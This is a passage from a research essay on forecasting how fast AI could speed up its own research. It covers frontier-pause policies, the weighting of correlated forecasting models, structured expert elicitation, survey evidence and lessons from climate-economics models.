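Pauses this frequent also start to act like a continuous friction. A forecaster can include them in every run by drawing the total pause time from a range, perhaps one to nine months, and use separate scenario branches only for rarer events. Anyone extrapolating from Anthropic's pace in autumn 2026 should add less pause time, because that pace probably already reflects some of the interruptions.

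Anthropic is also trying out a rule that, for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Security and safety research is exempt. The wait adds a delay to the feedback loop, so the delay equation applies. If training already takes half a year, a 14-day wait lowers the growth rate by about 3% when g is 2 a year and by about 5% when g is 20 a year. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* contrasts these 14 days with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the whole industry. A 75-day wait, the middle of that range, would lower the growth rate by about 12% and 20% in the same two cases.

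### Rivals and governments

A pause by the leading developer delays the first arrival of a milestone at most until a rival reaches it. If the leader pauses for P months, and its closest rival is L months behind and pauses for R months, the first arrival slips by the smaller of P and L + R. For example, if the leader pauses for six months and a rival two months behind pauses for one month, the milestone slips by three months.

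*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, who considers six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, limits that apply only to American companies could delay the first arrival by at most six to 12 months, and the two-year delay in the government branch would need China's cooperation or some way of slowing Chinese developers. Shortening that delay to nine months raises the chance of takeoff in under three years to about 40% in that branch and from 45% to 48% overall.

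In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland argues that such a cap would leave the risk too high. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and therefore probably an international agreement. He wants an immediate pause followed by negotiations with China. If those failed, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead. A forecaster could turn this into two branches for government action, one with a delay of up to about a year and the other with a delay of many years. In the second, almost no takeoff would finish within three years.

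The 2026 pauses are weak evidence about the probability of either branch, because companies chose all of them. Anthropic's August post distinguishes pacing within a company from pacing across the field, which it says requires coordination between government and industry. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing in Washington and that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Amodei wants a law that lets the authorities block training or internal use of a model if it poses unacceptable risks. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On this evidence, compulsory waits of a few months look more likely than a halt of several years, though a serious incident could change that quickly.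 Forecasters who want a numerical probability have to rely on judgement or ask experts.

### Similar models make similar mistakes

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project compared the dates that several models give for human-level AI. With Davidson's settings, the Full Takeoff Model gave 2040 when it launched in 2023. With newer data on compute and algorithms, its median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE gives 2034 with its median parameters.

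Averaging the Full Takeoff Model's updated date of about 2030 with GATE's 2034 gives 2032. The four-year gap between the models is little reassurance, because new data alone had moved the Full Takeoff Model by about ten years. Both models also base the compute needed for human-level AI on a comparison with the human brain, and both arrive at around 10^36 FLOP. If AI needs far less than that, both dates are too late, and averaging them doesn't correct the error.

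Suppose n models have errors with the same variance v, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The variance of their average is

v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

Averaging m independent models would give a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent models:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Four models with a correlation of 0.7 are worth 4/3.1, or about 1.3 independent ones.

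| Correlation | Four models | Ten models | Any number, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If each model's date has a typical error of five years, averaging four independent models cuts the error to 2.5 years. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.7, averaging cuts it only to about 4.4 years.

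Nobody can measure ρ, the correlation between the models' errors, for takeoff models, since no takeoff has finished. A forecaster can estimate it by splitting each model's error into a part that all the models share and a part of its own. An error in a compute requirement that all the models use belongs in the shared part, while a programming mistake in one model belongs in the separate part. If the shared part has a standard deviation of five years and the separate part 3.3 years, ρ is 25/(25 + 10.9), or about 0.7.

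A model built on different evidence adds more to a combined forecast than another brain-based one. The AI Futures Model's December 2025 estimate of the compute requirement is based on time horizons, but its equation for software research is similar to those in the brain-based models, so its errors are not independent of theirs. If its errors have a correlation of 0.3 with those of each of the two brain-based models, and the errors of those two have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, the three models are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. Three brain-based models, all correlated at 0.7, would be equivalent to 1.25.

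### Choosing the weights

Equal weights are the simplest choice and need no record of past accuracy, but they let anyone gain influence by publishing near-copies of a model. If five versions of GATE and one version of the AI Futures Model each get a sixth of the weight, GATE's assumptions determine most of the forecast. Dividing the weight among families of models first, then within each family, fixes this. Epoch AI did something similar when it pooled its models separately from forecasts made by judgement.

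Performance weights favour models that have predicted well. One method makes each weight proportional to 1 divided by the squared error. If one model missed a past date by two years and another by four, their weights are 80% and 20%. Takeoff models have made only a few predictions that can be checked so far. For example, the Full Takeoff Model predicted software progress that was too slow, and GATE predicted far too much early investment. Neither miss tests how well the model describes the feedback loop once AI does most of the research. Updating a model's inputs also creates a new version with no track record.

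Bayesian model averaging multiplies each model's initial weight by the probability it gave to what then happened, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose two models start with equal weights, and model A gives each of five independent observations a probability of 10% while model B gives each one 5%. Each observation doubles A's weight relative to B's, so after all five A has 97% of the weight, even though it gave the whole series a probability of only 1 in 100,000. The method can therefore give almost all the weight to a model that predicted poorly, if the other models did worse.

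This is a danger for takeoff forecasts because Potlogea and Ho think existing models of AI and growth, including their own, are probably misspecified, meaning the equations are wrong in some important way. A forecaster can guard against this by including a third option, "none of these models", with a wide distribution. If this option starts with 10% of the weight, A and B share the rest, and the third option assigned each observation a probability of 20%, then after five observations it has about 87% of the weight and A has 12%. The forecast then depends mostly on what the forecaster expects if every model is wrong, which can be estimated from a reference class or by judgement. Climate modellers, who also pool models with shared assumptions, face the same problem.

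### Scenarios without weights

Economists who write about AI often describe several futures and leave readers to judge how likely each is. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models human work as tasks of different complexity, with technology automating ever more complex ones. Wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to the accumulation of capital. If automation is slow enough, people always have enough work and wages may rise forever. If the tasks people can do have a maximum complexity and AI reaches it, wages collapse. They can fall before then if automation outpaces the growth of capital. Korinek and Suh's summary attaches no probabilities to these outcomes.

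In *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, Anton Korinek (2023) came closer to assigning weights. In one of his three scenarios, workers displaced by AI move to new jobs that are more productive on average. In the other two, artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives within 20 years or within five. He estimated that each scenario had a probability above 10%. If the three cover every possibility, his estimates only place each scenario's probability between 10% and 80%, and the chance of AGI within 20 years between 20% and 90%.

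The main argument for weighting scenarios is that readers assign weights anyway, usually without noticing. Three scenarios side by side can look equally likely, and a single vivid one can look like a prediction, as happened with *AI 2027*. Explicit weights also let others criticise the forecaster's view and score it later. People deciding how much to spend on preparations need at least a rough idea of the odds.

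No record supports a choice between 10% and 20% for government limits, but a range would express that doubt better than leaving out the number, which makes a reader no less uncertain. A stronger argument against weighting than the usual one, false precision, is that some branches depend on the people reading the forecast. A government considering a compulsory pause has no use for the probability that it will order one, but it needs to know what would happen with the pause and without it. Amodei (2026) makes a related point about risk in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices change the odds.

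The weights given to scenarios can also affect the outcomes being predicted. GATE's planner invests less at the start if automation might stall, and companies that think their rivals are unlikely to pause may be less willing to pause.

Forecasters can meet most of these objections by publishing the conditional forecast for each branch beside the weights and the total. In the three-branch example, suppose the probability not assigned to government limits stays split two to one between no slowdown and company pauses. The chance of a takeoff in under three years then stays above 40% as long as government limits are less than about 26% likely. Readers who disagree about whether government limits are 5% or 20% likely can still agree that the chance of such a takeoff is above 40%.

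## Asking experts how large the frictions are

Forecasters need a probability for government limits if they build a scenario tree, and a length for any delay they add. Often no data set contains either. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, say that people turn to expert elicitation when they must make critical decisions and data are absent or uninformative. In structured elicitation, a facilitator follows a fixed procedure to turn specialists' judgements into probability distributions. A takeoff model can then sample its frictions from those distributions, as it does its other parameters.

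### The procedure

The facilitator first defines a quantity that somebody could measure, such as the number of months between two dated events, because nobody could check an answer to "How much will slow adoption matter?" The experts then practise giving quantiles on questions whose answers they learn straight away. A quantile is a value that the true answer has a given chance of falling below, so an expert who gives 2, 5 and 12 months as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles thinks there is a 90% chance that the answer lies between 2 and 12 months. Practice shows people when their ranges are too narrow, as they often are at first.

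The facilitator next asks seed questions, whose answers the facilitator knows and the experts do not, and then asks the questions of interest. In many versions of the procedure, the experts answer alone, see one another's answers, discuss the differences and answer again. The facilitator then combines the results into one distribution.

*Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, by Soares, Colson and colleagues, compares five versions of this procedure for healthcare decisions. Three of them show the main choices.

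| Protocol | Discussion | Combining the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cooke's classical model | Not required | Weighted average, with weights from the seed questions |
| Sheffield framework | After private estimates | The group agrees on one distribution |
| IDEA | Between two rounds of private estimates | Average of the second round |

The Sheffield framework has no seed questions. The facilitator asks the group what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. This can bring out reasons that would be lost in an average, but the facilitator needs skill to stop a confident speaker from swaying the rest.

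IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. According to Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, a diverse group of experts investigate the problem separately and give anonymous estimates, then discuss the results and estimate again. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* recommends asking each question in four steps, first for the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then the best guess, and finally how confident the expert is that the range contains the truth.

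The protocol also works remotely. This helps because conservation projects can rarely pay for face-to-face meetings or a trained facilitator, as Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018) notes. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people in eight groups made estimates about 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, and the researchers later scored the estimates against what happened. The groups' pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individual members. Remote, anonymous answers would also suit AI researchers, who work for competing companies and may not want colleagues to see their forecasts.

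### Weighting experts by their answers to seed questions

In Cooke's model, an expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score. Suppose two experts give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for ten seed questions. Each set of quantiles divides the possible answers into four bins. For a well-calibrated expert, the true answer should fall in these bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

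| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers below the 5% quantile | 1 | 2 |
| Between the 5% and 50% quantiles | 4 | 3 |
| Between the 50% and 95% quantiles | 4 | 3 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 1 | 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Information score | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Product | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Weight | 80% | 20% |

The calibration score starts from the statistic

2N × sum over bins of s × ln(s/p)

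where N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in a bin, and p is the share that should have. The statistic is 0.89 for A and 6.2 for B. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which is about 83% for A and 10% for B. The information score, which this example simply assumes, rewards narrow ranges. B's ranges are narrower, but they missed the truth too often to make up for it.

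Suppose A gives a 40% chance that a delay will last less than six months, and B gives a 90% chance. The weighted average is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50%, compared with 65% if both had equal weight.

The evidence for these weights is mixed. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which Cooke and a colleague found that teachers at a technical institution scored better than its students on technical questions, as expected. But when the researchers compared Cooke's weights with equal weights, they judged the results by Cooke's own scores on the same seed questions that had set the weights, which may have automatically favoured his method.

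Critics also object that the weights depend on which seed questions the facilitator picks, and that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, so experts might score better by reporting something other than what they believe. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) adds that a perfectly calibrated expert can score very badly if one shared anomaly affects many of the seed questions. For a takeoff model, ten seed questions about AI progress in 2026 would be vulnerable to this, since an unusually fast year would push most of the answers in the same direction. Using questions that cover several years and include topics such as chip factories and the adoption of older software would reduce the risk. More questions give a better estimate of each expert's skill but take more of the experts' time, and *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation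 using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) recommends weighing that time against the gain in accuracy.

### Three questions for a takeoff model

A forecaster could ask experts at AI companies for 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles on questions like these:

- Adoption lag: A developer's finished AI system first completes a certain kind of research task, such as finding the bug in a failed training run, in at least half of its attempts. How many months pass before at least half of the developer's researchers use AI for that kind of task every week?
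- Compute queues: What share of a typical research project's length does waiting for computing time take up now? What share would it take up if the developer had ten times as much research labour and the same chips?
- Minimum cycle: Suppose AI does all the coding, analysis and checking. What is the smallest number of days in which a developer could train a new generation of AI, test it and put it to work on research?

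An AI system speeds up research only once researchers use it, so the adoption lag is a delay inside the feedback loop. Suppose the pooled quantiles are 1, 4 and 16 months. Each is four times the one before, so they fit a lognormal distribution with a median of four months and a standard deviation, in natural logarithms, of ln 4/1.645, or 0.84. Each Monte Carlo run draws a lag τ and puts it into the delay equation, s = g × e^(−sτ). The table uses g = 2 a year.

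| Adoption lag | Growth rate s, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 4.2 months |
| 1 month (5% quantile) | 1.73 | 4.8 months |
| 4 months (median) | 1.30 | 6.4 months |
| 16 months (95% quantile) | 0.74 | 11.2 months |

If the model already includes a three-month training delay, the forecaster should add the adoption lag to it, because adoption starts when training ends. With an adoption lag of four months, the total delay τ is seven months, and the doubling time rises from 5.9 months with the training delay alone to 7.8 months.

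The forecaster can calculate a stretch factor from the experts' answers about compute queues. If waiting takes up 20% of a project now and would take up 60% later, research speed falls from 80% of its potential to 40%, so the forecaster should halve the growth rate.

The minimum cycle is the part of the delay that AI cannot shorten. If that part is f, the whole delay today is τ₀, and AI makes everything else v times as fast, the future delay is

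τ = f + (τ₀ − f)/v

A seven-month cycle is about 210 days. If 30 of those days cannot be shortened and AI speeds up the rest tenfold, the cycle falls to 48 days.

*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* is a precedent for using experts' answers as inputs in this way. It puts forecasts from a 2022 tournament run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute into an Epoch AI model of when transformative AI will arrive. Epoch AI's default inputs, which extrapolate past trends, gave a median arrival year of 2036.

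### Keeping the model's own frictions out of the answers

*Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used Cooke's method and asked experts to consider every factor that could push prices up or down. That suits an all-things-considered forecast, but to estimate a single friction, a facilitator should tell the experts to leave out everything the model already contains.

Which frictions the experts should leave out depends on the model. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 model simulates training runs, so the adoption question measures time from the end of training. That model also counts compute for experiments as an input to research, so its users should skip the question about queues. Users of Davidson's model should count only the months beyond the year it already allows for changing workflows. If a model assumes no pauses, the facilitator should tell the experts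 to assume none either.

The facilitator should also ask how large each friction was in the years the model's data come from. The question about queues already does this. The past adoption lag matters only if AI was already doing a good deal of the research in those years.

Even a careful question can fail, because an expert estimating the effect of slow adoption may also include the effect of late chip deliveries. If experts give a short written reason with each answer, the facilitator can find such cases and ask again.

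### What experts have answered so far

The best-known surveys ask experts for dates. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry staff, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If most of the panel does come to agree, the median expert expects that to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

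Those years assume that the event happens before 2100. Multiplying the 80% chance that it does by the 50% chance of 2050 or earlier gives about 40%, and interpolating between the experts' quartiles puts the overall median nearer 2058. That date is rough because it combines the medians of separate questions. Neither date measures a friction, because if a takeoff model gives 2032 and the panel gives 2050, the experts may expect long delays or may think the technology is harder to develop.

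In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) came closer to a measurement by asking about the economy under three stated levels of AI capability in 2030. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The researchers told them that the scenarios described capabilities, not adoption, and that regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay deployment. The economists gave an average probability of 14% to the "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

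| US economic growth per year | Economists | AI professionals |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, all things considered | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| 2045–2049, all things considered | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| 2045–2049, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% |

Economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. They cited electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity measurably. The gap between their growth forecasts and a model's at the same level of capability is therefore an estimate of the combined friction between what AI can do and what the economy produces. But the gap also reflects an ageing population, trade wars and doubts about growth theory, all of which the economists mentioned or could have had in mind. A forecaster who cuts *GATE*'s growth rates to match the economists and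 then adds an adoption lag would count slow adoption twice.

Karger and colleagues' main results report the median of the respondents' 10th percentiles and the median of their 90th percentiles, which hides much of the disagreement. In the rapid scenario for 2045–2049, the economists' median 90th percentile was 7.0%, but averaging their whole distributions gives a 90th percentile of 8.4%. A Monte Carlo run should use averaged distributions like these.

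For frictions inside AI research, the closest evidence is a pilot that METR (2025) ran with the institute. Eight forecasters with experience of AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that the pace of AI progress would triple, meaning that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. On the assumption that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

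Both groups therefore thought that even very capable AI researchers would probably not triple the pace of progress by 2029. Their forecasts reflect the combined effect of the frictions between research ability and faster progress, including any slowdown in the growth of compute. A forecaster can check a takeoff model against them by picking out the runs in which AI reaches that ability by 2027 and counting how many show the pace tripling before 2029. If 70% do, either the model's frictions are too weak or the panel was too pessimistic about AI's effect. METR calls the results only suggestive, and with eight experts, one changed answer can move the median a long way.

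Interviews with experts can identify frictions but rarely measure them. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. They expected the next five years of automation to come mainly from engineering work such as coding and debugging. Two expected AI to take over half or more of their current work in that time, two expected only modest help, and four were in between. The obstacles they named were unreliability, weak open-ended planning, difficulty using long documents, shallow reasoning and a lack of novelty. Some added that researchers need to know the details of their own code, and that running many agents takes a lot of compute. These answers could supply the topics for an elicitation, but they don't provide estimates in months to put in a model.

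Researchers have also asked what would follow full automation. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites interview-based research estimating that progress could speed up by two to 20 times. That range allows for any frictions the interviewees considered.

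### Wording and the choice of experts

Small changes of wording can move an answer by decades. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The answers also depended on whether researchers gave probabilities for stated years or years for stated probabilities.

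A facilitator can reduce this problem by asking about a friction in both forms, for example the median lag in months and the chance that the lag will be under six months, and following up with anyone whose answers conflict. Karger and colleagues checked that each person's scenario probabilities added up to 100% and that their scenario forecasts were consistent with their overall forecast, then invited people to revise. The checks changed the combined results only a little. Discussion between rounds also helps, because experts often find that they have read the question differently. If the answers still conflict, the forecaster can widen the distribution to cover both.

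The choice of experts matters about as much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes 421 forecasters, most of whom came through an AI newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The institute's panel gave 2050, using a definition that leaves out physical work. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey. They reweighted the economists by experience and continent, but reweighting can't correct for unrecorded differences between those who answered and those who did not.

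### Forecasts that progress has overtaken

Experts have recently expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a comment on the post, this meant solving five problems out of 15, when earlier models had solved three between them. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the best time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR had already published a figure of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

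Such misses are a reason to distrust the panel's dates, but they are weaker evidence against its views on delays, because somebody who underestimates the next model may still know how long a company takes to adopt one. The questions the panel missed can also serve as seed questions. The institute plans to identify its most accurate forecasters and see what they believe about other topics, which is close to what Cooke's method does. For frictions, though, the record should include questions about frictions, such as how long a particular company took to put its last model into use.

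### Few experts and no precedent

Nobody has worked at a company where AI does most of the research, so no expert can report how long anything takes there. Adding experts helps only a little if they rely on the same few examples. Eight experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 give as much information as 1.8 independent ones, by the formula for correlated models. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in forecasts and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half, so a forecaster who kept only the panel's median would lose both sources of variation.

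Asking about parts that have precedents is a better reply than the usual one, which is that we ask experts because data is lacking. Researchers have adopted new tools and queued for chips for years, so they can judge the adoption lag and the present queues from experience. Only the minimum cycle and the second half of the question about queues require them to imagine a company nobody has seen, so their answers to those parts should have wider ranges.

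### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can also be wrong about their own work. In 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of their tasks. Willison, a software developer, summarises the design on his blog. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, and Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. The developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

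If that means they thought their tasks took 80% of the usual time, when they took 119%, they overstated AI's help by a factor of about 1.5. Technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times to METR in early 2026, and dividing those by 1.5 would leave 0.9 to 1.3 times. Nobody has shown that the 2026 reports contain the same error, but a forecaster who uses self-reported speed-ups should allow for it.

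The trial covered early 2025 tools and familiar code. In METR's second study, ten of the original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more (METR, 2026). These estimates gave the uplifts of 1.2 and 1.04 in the automated-coder calculation. The study lost developers who expected AI to help, and according to Dubach, 30% to 50% of the participants held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR thinks that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before (quoted in Birchtree, *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026), but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

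This objection applies to the question about queues, since researchers may misjudge how long they wait. Companies' computing systems record when a job joins the queue and when it starts, so a facilitator with access to those records can replace the present-day half of the answer with a measurement. Comparing the researchers' guesses with the records also gives the facilitator a seed question about the friction itself. If researchers thought they waited 40% of the time and the records show 20%, their guesses about queues in a much larger workforce should get less weight.

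## How climate modelling handles omitted processes

Economists who model climate change have been correcting for missing processes since about 1990, and they have tried devices that takeoff forecasters have not. Their main tools are integrated assessment models, which combine knowledge from several fields in one framework. (Epoch AI borrowed the name for GATE.) One of the best known is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which William Nordhaus and his colleagues developed at Yale. In DICE, production causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces output. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, set the share of world output lost at

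D = 0.003467 × T²

where T is the warming in °C since pre-industrial times. The formula gives a loss of 3.1% at 3°C and 12.5% at 6°C. Modellers use such formulas to calculate the social cost of carbon, which is the total future harm, in present money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Leaving out a kind of harm makes that cost too low, much as leaving out a friction makes a takeoff too fast.

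### A percentage for the missing harms

For years Nordhaus added a flat 25% to the climate damages that economists had measured, to account for biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, political reactions, catastrophes and uncertainty in the estimates. In *A Survey of Global Impacts of Climate Change*, Nordhaus and Moffat (2017) estimated a loss of 2.04% of income at 3°C of warming with the markup, which implies about 1.63% without it.

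A percentage markup raises the damage curve without changing its shape, and it grows as economists measure more of the harm. If they learn to measure the harm from wildfires, and measured damages rise from 1.6% of output to 2%, a 25% markup for unmeasured harm rises from 0.4 points to 0.5, although fewer harms remain unmeasured. In 2023 Barrage and Nordhaus added percentage points of output instead. They started with 1.62% from published studies, then added one point for tipping points and, by judgement, half a point for everything else. The total was about 3.12% at 3°C, and the two additions make up almost half of it.

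Davidson's 30% stretch does for takeoff models what Nordhaus's 25% increase does for climate damages. It is just as easy to apply and has the same flaw: it grows when a modeller adds a friction to the equations, though it should shrink because fewer frictions are now left out. But Nordhaus had better grounds for the direction of his adjustment, because most of the omitted harms he listed could only raise the total.

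### Building the missing process

The one-point addition for tipping points came from Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a large part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, changes into a different state. The researchers found 52 papers that modelled the economic consequences of at least one tipping point, but many used crude stand-ins, such as an arbitrary cut in world output, and only 21 had a basis in physical science. They rebuilt the models in those 21 papers as modules of a single integrated assessment model, then ran it 10,000 times with and without the modules.

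| Tipping point | Change in the average social cost of carbon |
|---|---|
| Methane from the sea floor | +13.1% |
| Carbon from thawing permafrost | +8.4% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | +2.9% |
| Greenland ice sheet | +1.8% |
| Indian summer monsoon | +1.3% |
| Amazon rainforest dieback | +0.1% |
| Slower Atlantic Ocean circulation | −1.4% |
| Loss of Arctic sea ice and land snow | −1.7% |
| All eight together | +24.5% |

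Two of the omitted processes lower the estimated cost of climate change when included. A slower Atlantic circulation reduces warming in some countries. Ice and snow reflect sunlight, so losing them amplifies warming. Standard models assume this effect is constant, but it weakens as less ice and snow remain to melt.

The eight effects also add up to 24.5% when Dietz and colleagues calculate them one at a time, because some interactions strengthen the total and others weaken it. The six costly tipping points alone raise the cost by 28.9% when calculated together and by 27.6% when calculated separately and summed.

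The average increase was 24.5% and the median was 18.8%. When Dietz and colleagues varied all the uncertain parameters and scenarios, the average rose to 42.8%, and the cost at least doubled in about a tenth of the runs. More than half of the 24.5% comes from sea-floor methane, which adds between 4.1% and 49.2% depending on how much gas the scenario releases. Without the methane module, the increase would be about 11%. In the *Technical Summary* for its Fifth Assessment Report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, considered a large methane release this century unlikely.

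Barrage and Nordhaus then lost some detail when they added this result to DICE. Dietz and colleagues estimated that tipping points reduce consumption by around 1% at 3°C and 1.4% at 6°C. DICE adds the 1% through a coefficient on T², so the reduction grows to 4% at 6°C. Barrage and Nordhaus warn that their formula suits warming of 1°C to 4°C. A takeoff forecaster who enters a fixed delay as a stretch factor makes the same mistake, because the delay then grows with the length of the takeoff.

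Economists still disagree about whether the modules are enough. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) criticises the DICE manual for using a 2008 survey of tipping points to defend a smooth damage curve. CleanTechnica's *How Climate Economics Got the Risks Wrong* (2026) reports on a study by researchers associated with the University of Exeter and Carbon Tracker, which argues that widely used models still ignore shocks and cascading failures. By contrast, a critical review for the US Department of Energy (DOE, 2025) concludes that possible tipping points do not justify major revisions to the social cost of carbon. Dietz and colleagues replied to earlier critics that their figures were informative, though probably a lower bound. Their model leaves out some tipping points, including the dieback of northern forests, and 12 of the 56 possible interactions.

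Takeoff modellers could copy this method by building one model with modules for Forethought's retraining loop, Whitfill and Wu's shortage of compute for experiments, and AI's contribution to chip design, which Lifland found missing from his team's model. They could then switch the modules on separately and together. These modules would rest on weaker evidence than climate modules do, because geologists can measure how much carbon permafrost holds, but nobody has observed a research loop without people in it.

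### Relabelling the model range

The IPCC's Fifth Assessment based its projections for the end of the century on dozens of climate models. A range that covers the middle 90% of the models would normally get a 90% probability, but the panel called it only "likely", which it defines as a chance of at least 66%. According to GreenFacts, which reproduces the table of projections, the panel did this to allow for additional uncertainties and for different levels of confidence in the models.

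Relabelling the models' 90% range as "likely" widens the forecast without any new calculation. In a normal distribution, the middle 90% extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the average, and the middle 66% extends 0.954. If the models' 90% range holds only 66% of the probability, the standard deviation should be 1.645/0.954, or about 1.7, times the models' value. Because "likely" means at least 66%, the label allows no more widening than this.

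The same step can be applied to takeoff. The Full Takeoff Model gives takeoff times of 0.8, 2.9 and 12.5 years at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Making the spread 1.7 times as wide on a logarithmic scale, with the median fixed, moves the outer figures to about 0.3 and 36 years. Davidson's own figures were 0.3 and 20 years, so the rule matches his judgement about fast takeoffs but gives a much longer time for slow ones. The 66% was also a judgement, informed by decades of comparisons between climate models and measurements.

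The panel also reported two other kinds of uncertainty separately from the range. It said that only the collapse of the marine parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could push sea level substantially above the likely range this century, and it gave a rough limit for the extra rise. It had high confidence that thawing permafrost adds to warming, but low confidence in any estimate of how much. Takeoff forecasters can easily adopt both practices. For example, a forecaster can have high confidence that training time slows the feedback loop, but low confidence in whether it does so by 20% or threefold.

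### Constraining models that ran too hot

For the near term, the IPCC relied less on the raw model range. Climate Lab Book's *Near-term global surface temperature projections in IPCC AR5* shows the model results aligned to two base periods, 1986–2005 and 2006–2012, alongside observed temperatures. The IPCC gave its own likely range for 2016–2035, which was 0.3°C to 0.7°C warmer than 1986–2005.

The Sixth Assessment (2021) took this much further because some of its models simulated too much warming. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, ranged from about 1.8°C to 5.6°C in the new generation of models, and several of the most sensitive ones also simulated faster recent warming than thermometers had recorded. Averaging all the models would have carried that error into the projections.

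The panel instead estimated sensitivity from several lines of evidence, including the physics of processes such as cloud formation, the temperature record since the nineteenth century and traces of ancient climates. Its best estimate was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C. It then used that estimate and the observed warming to narrow its projections of future temperature. Nordhaus had done something similar on a small scale for DICE. *Revisiting the social cost of carbon* used a sensitivity of 3.1°C, taken from an analysis that updated estimates from earlier studies with observations and model results.

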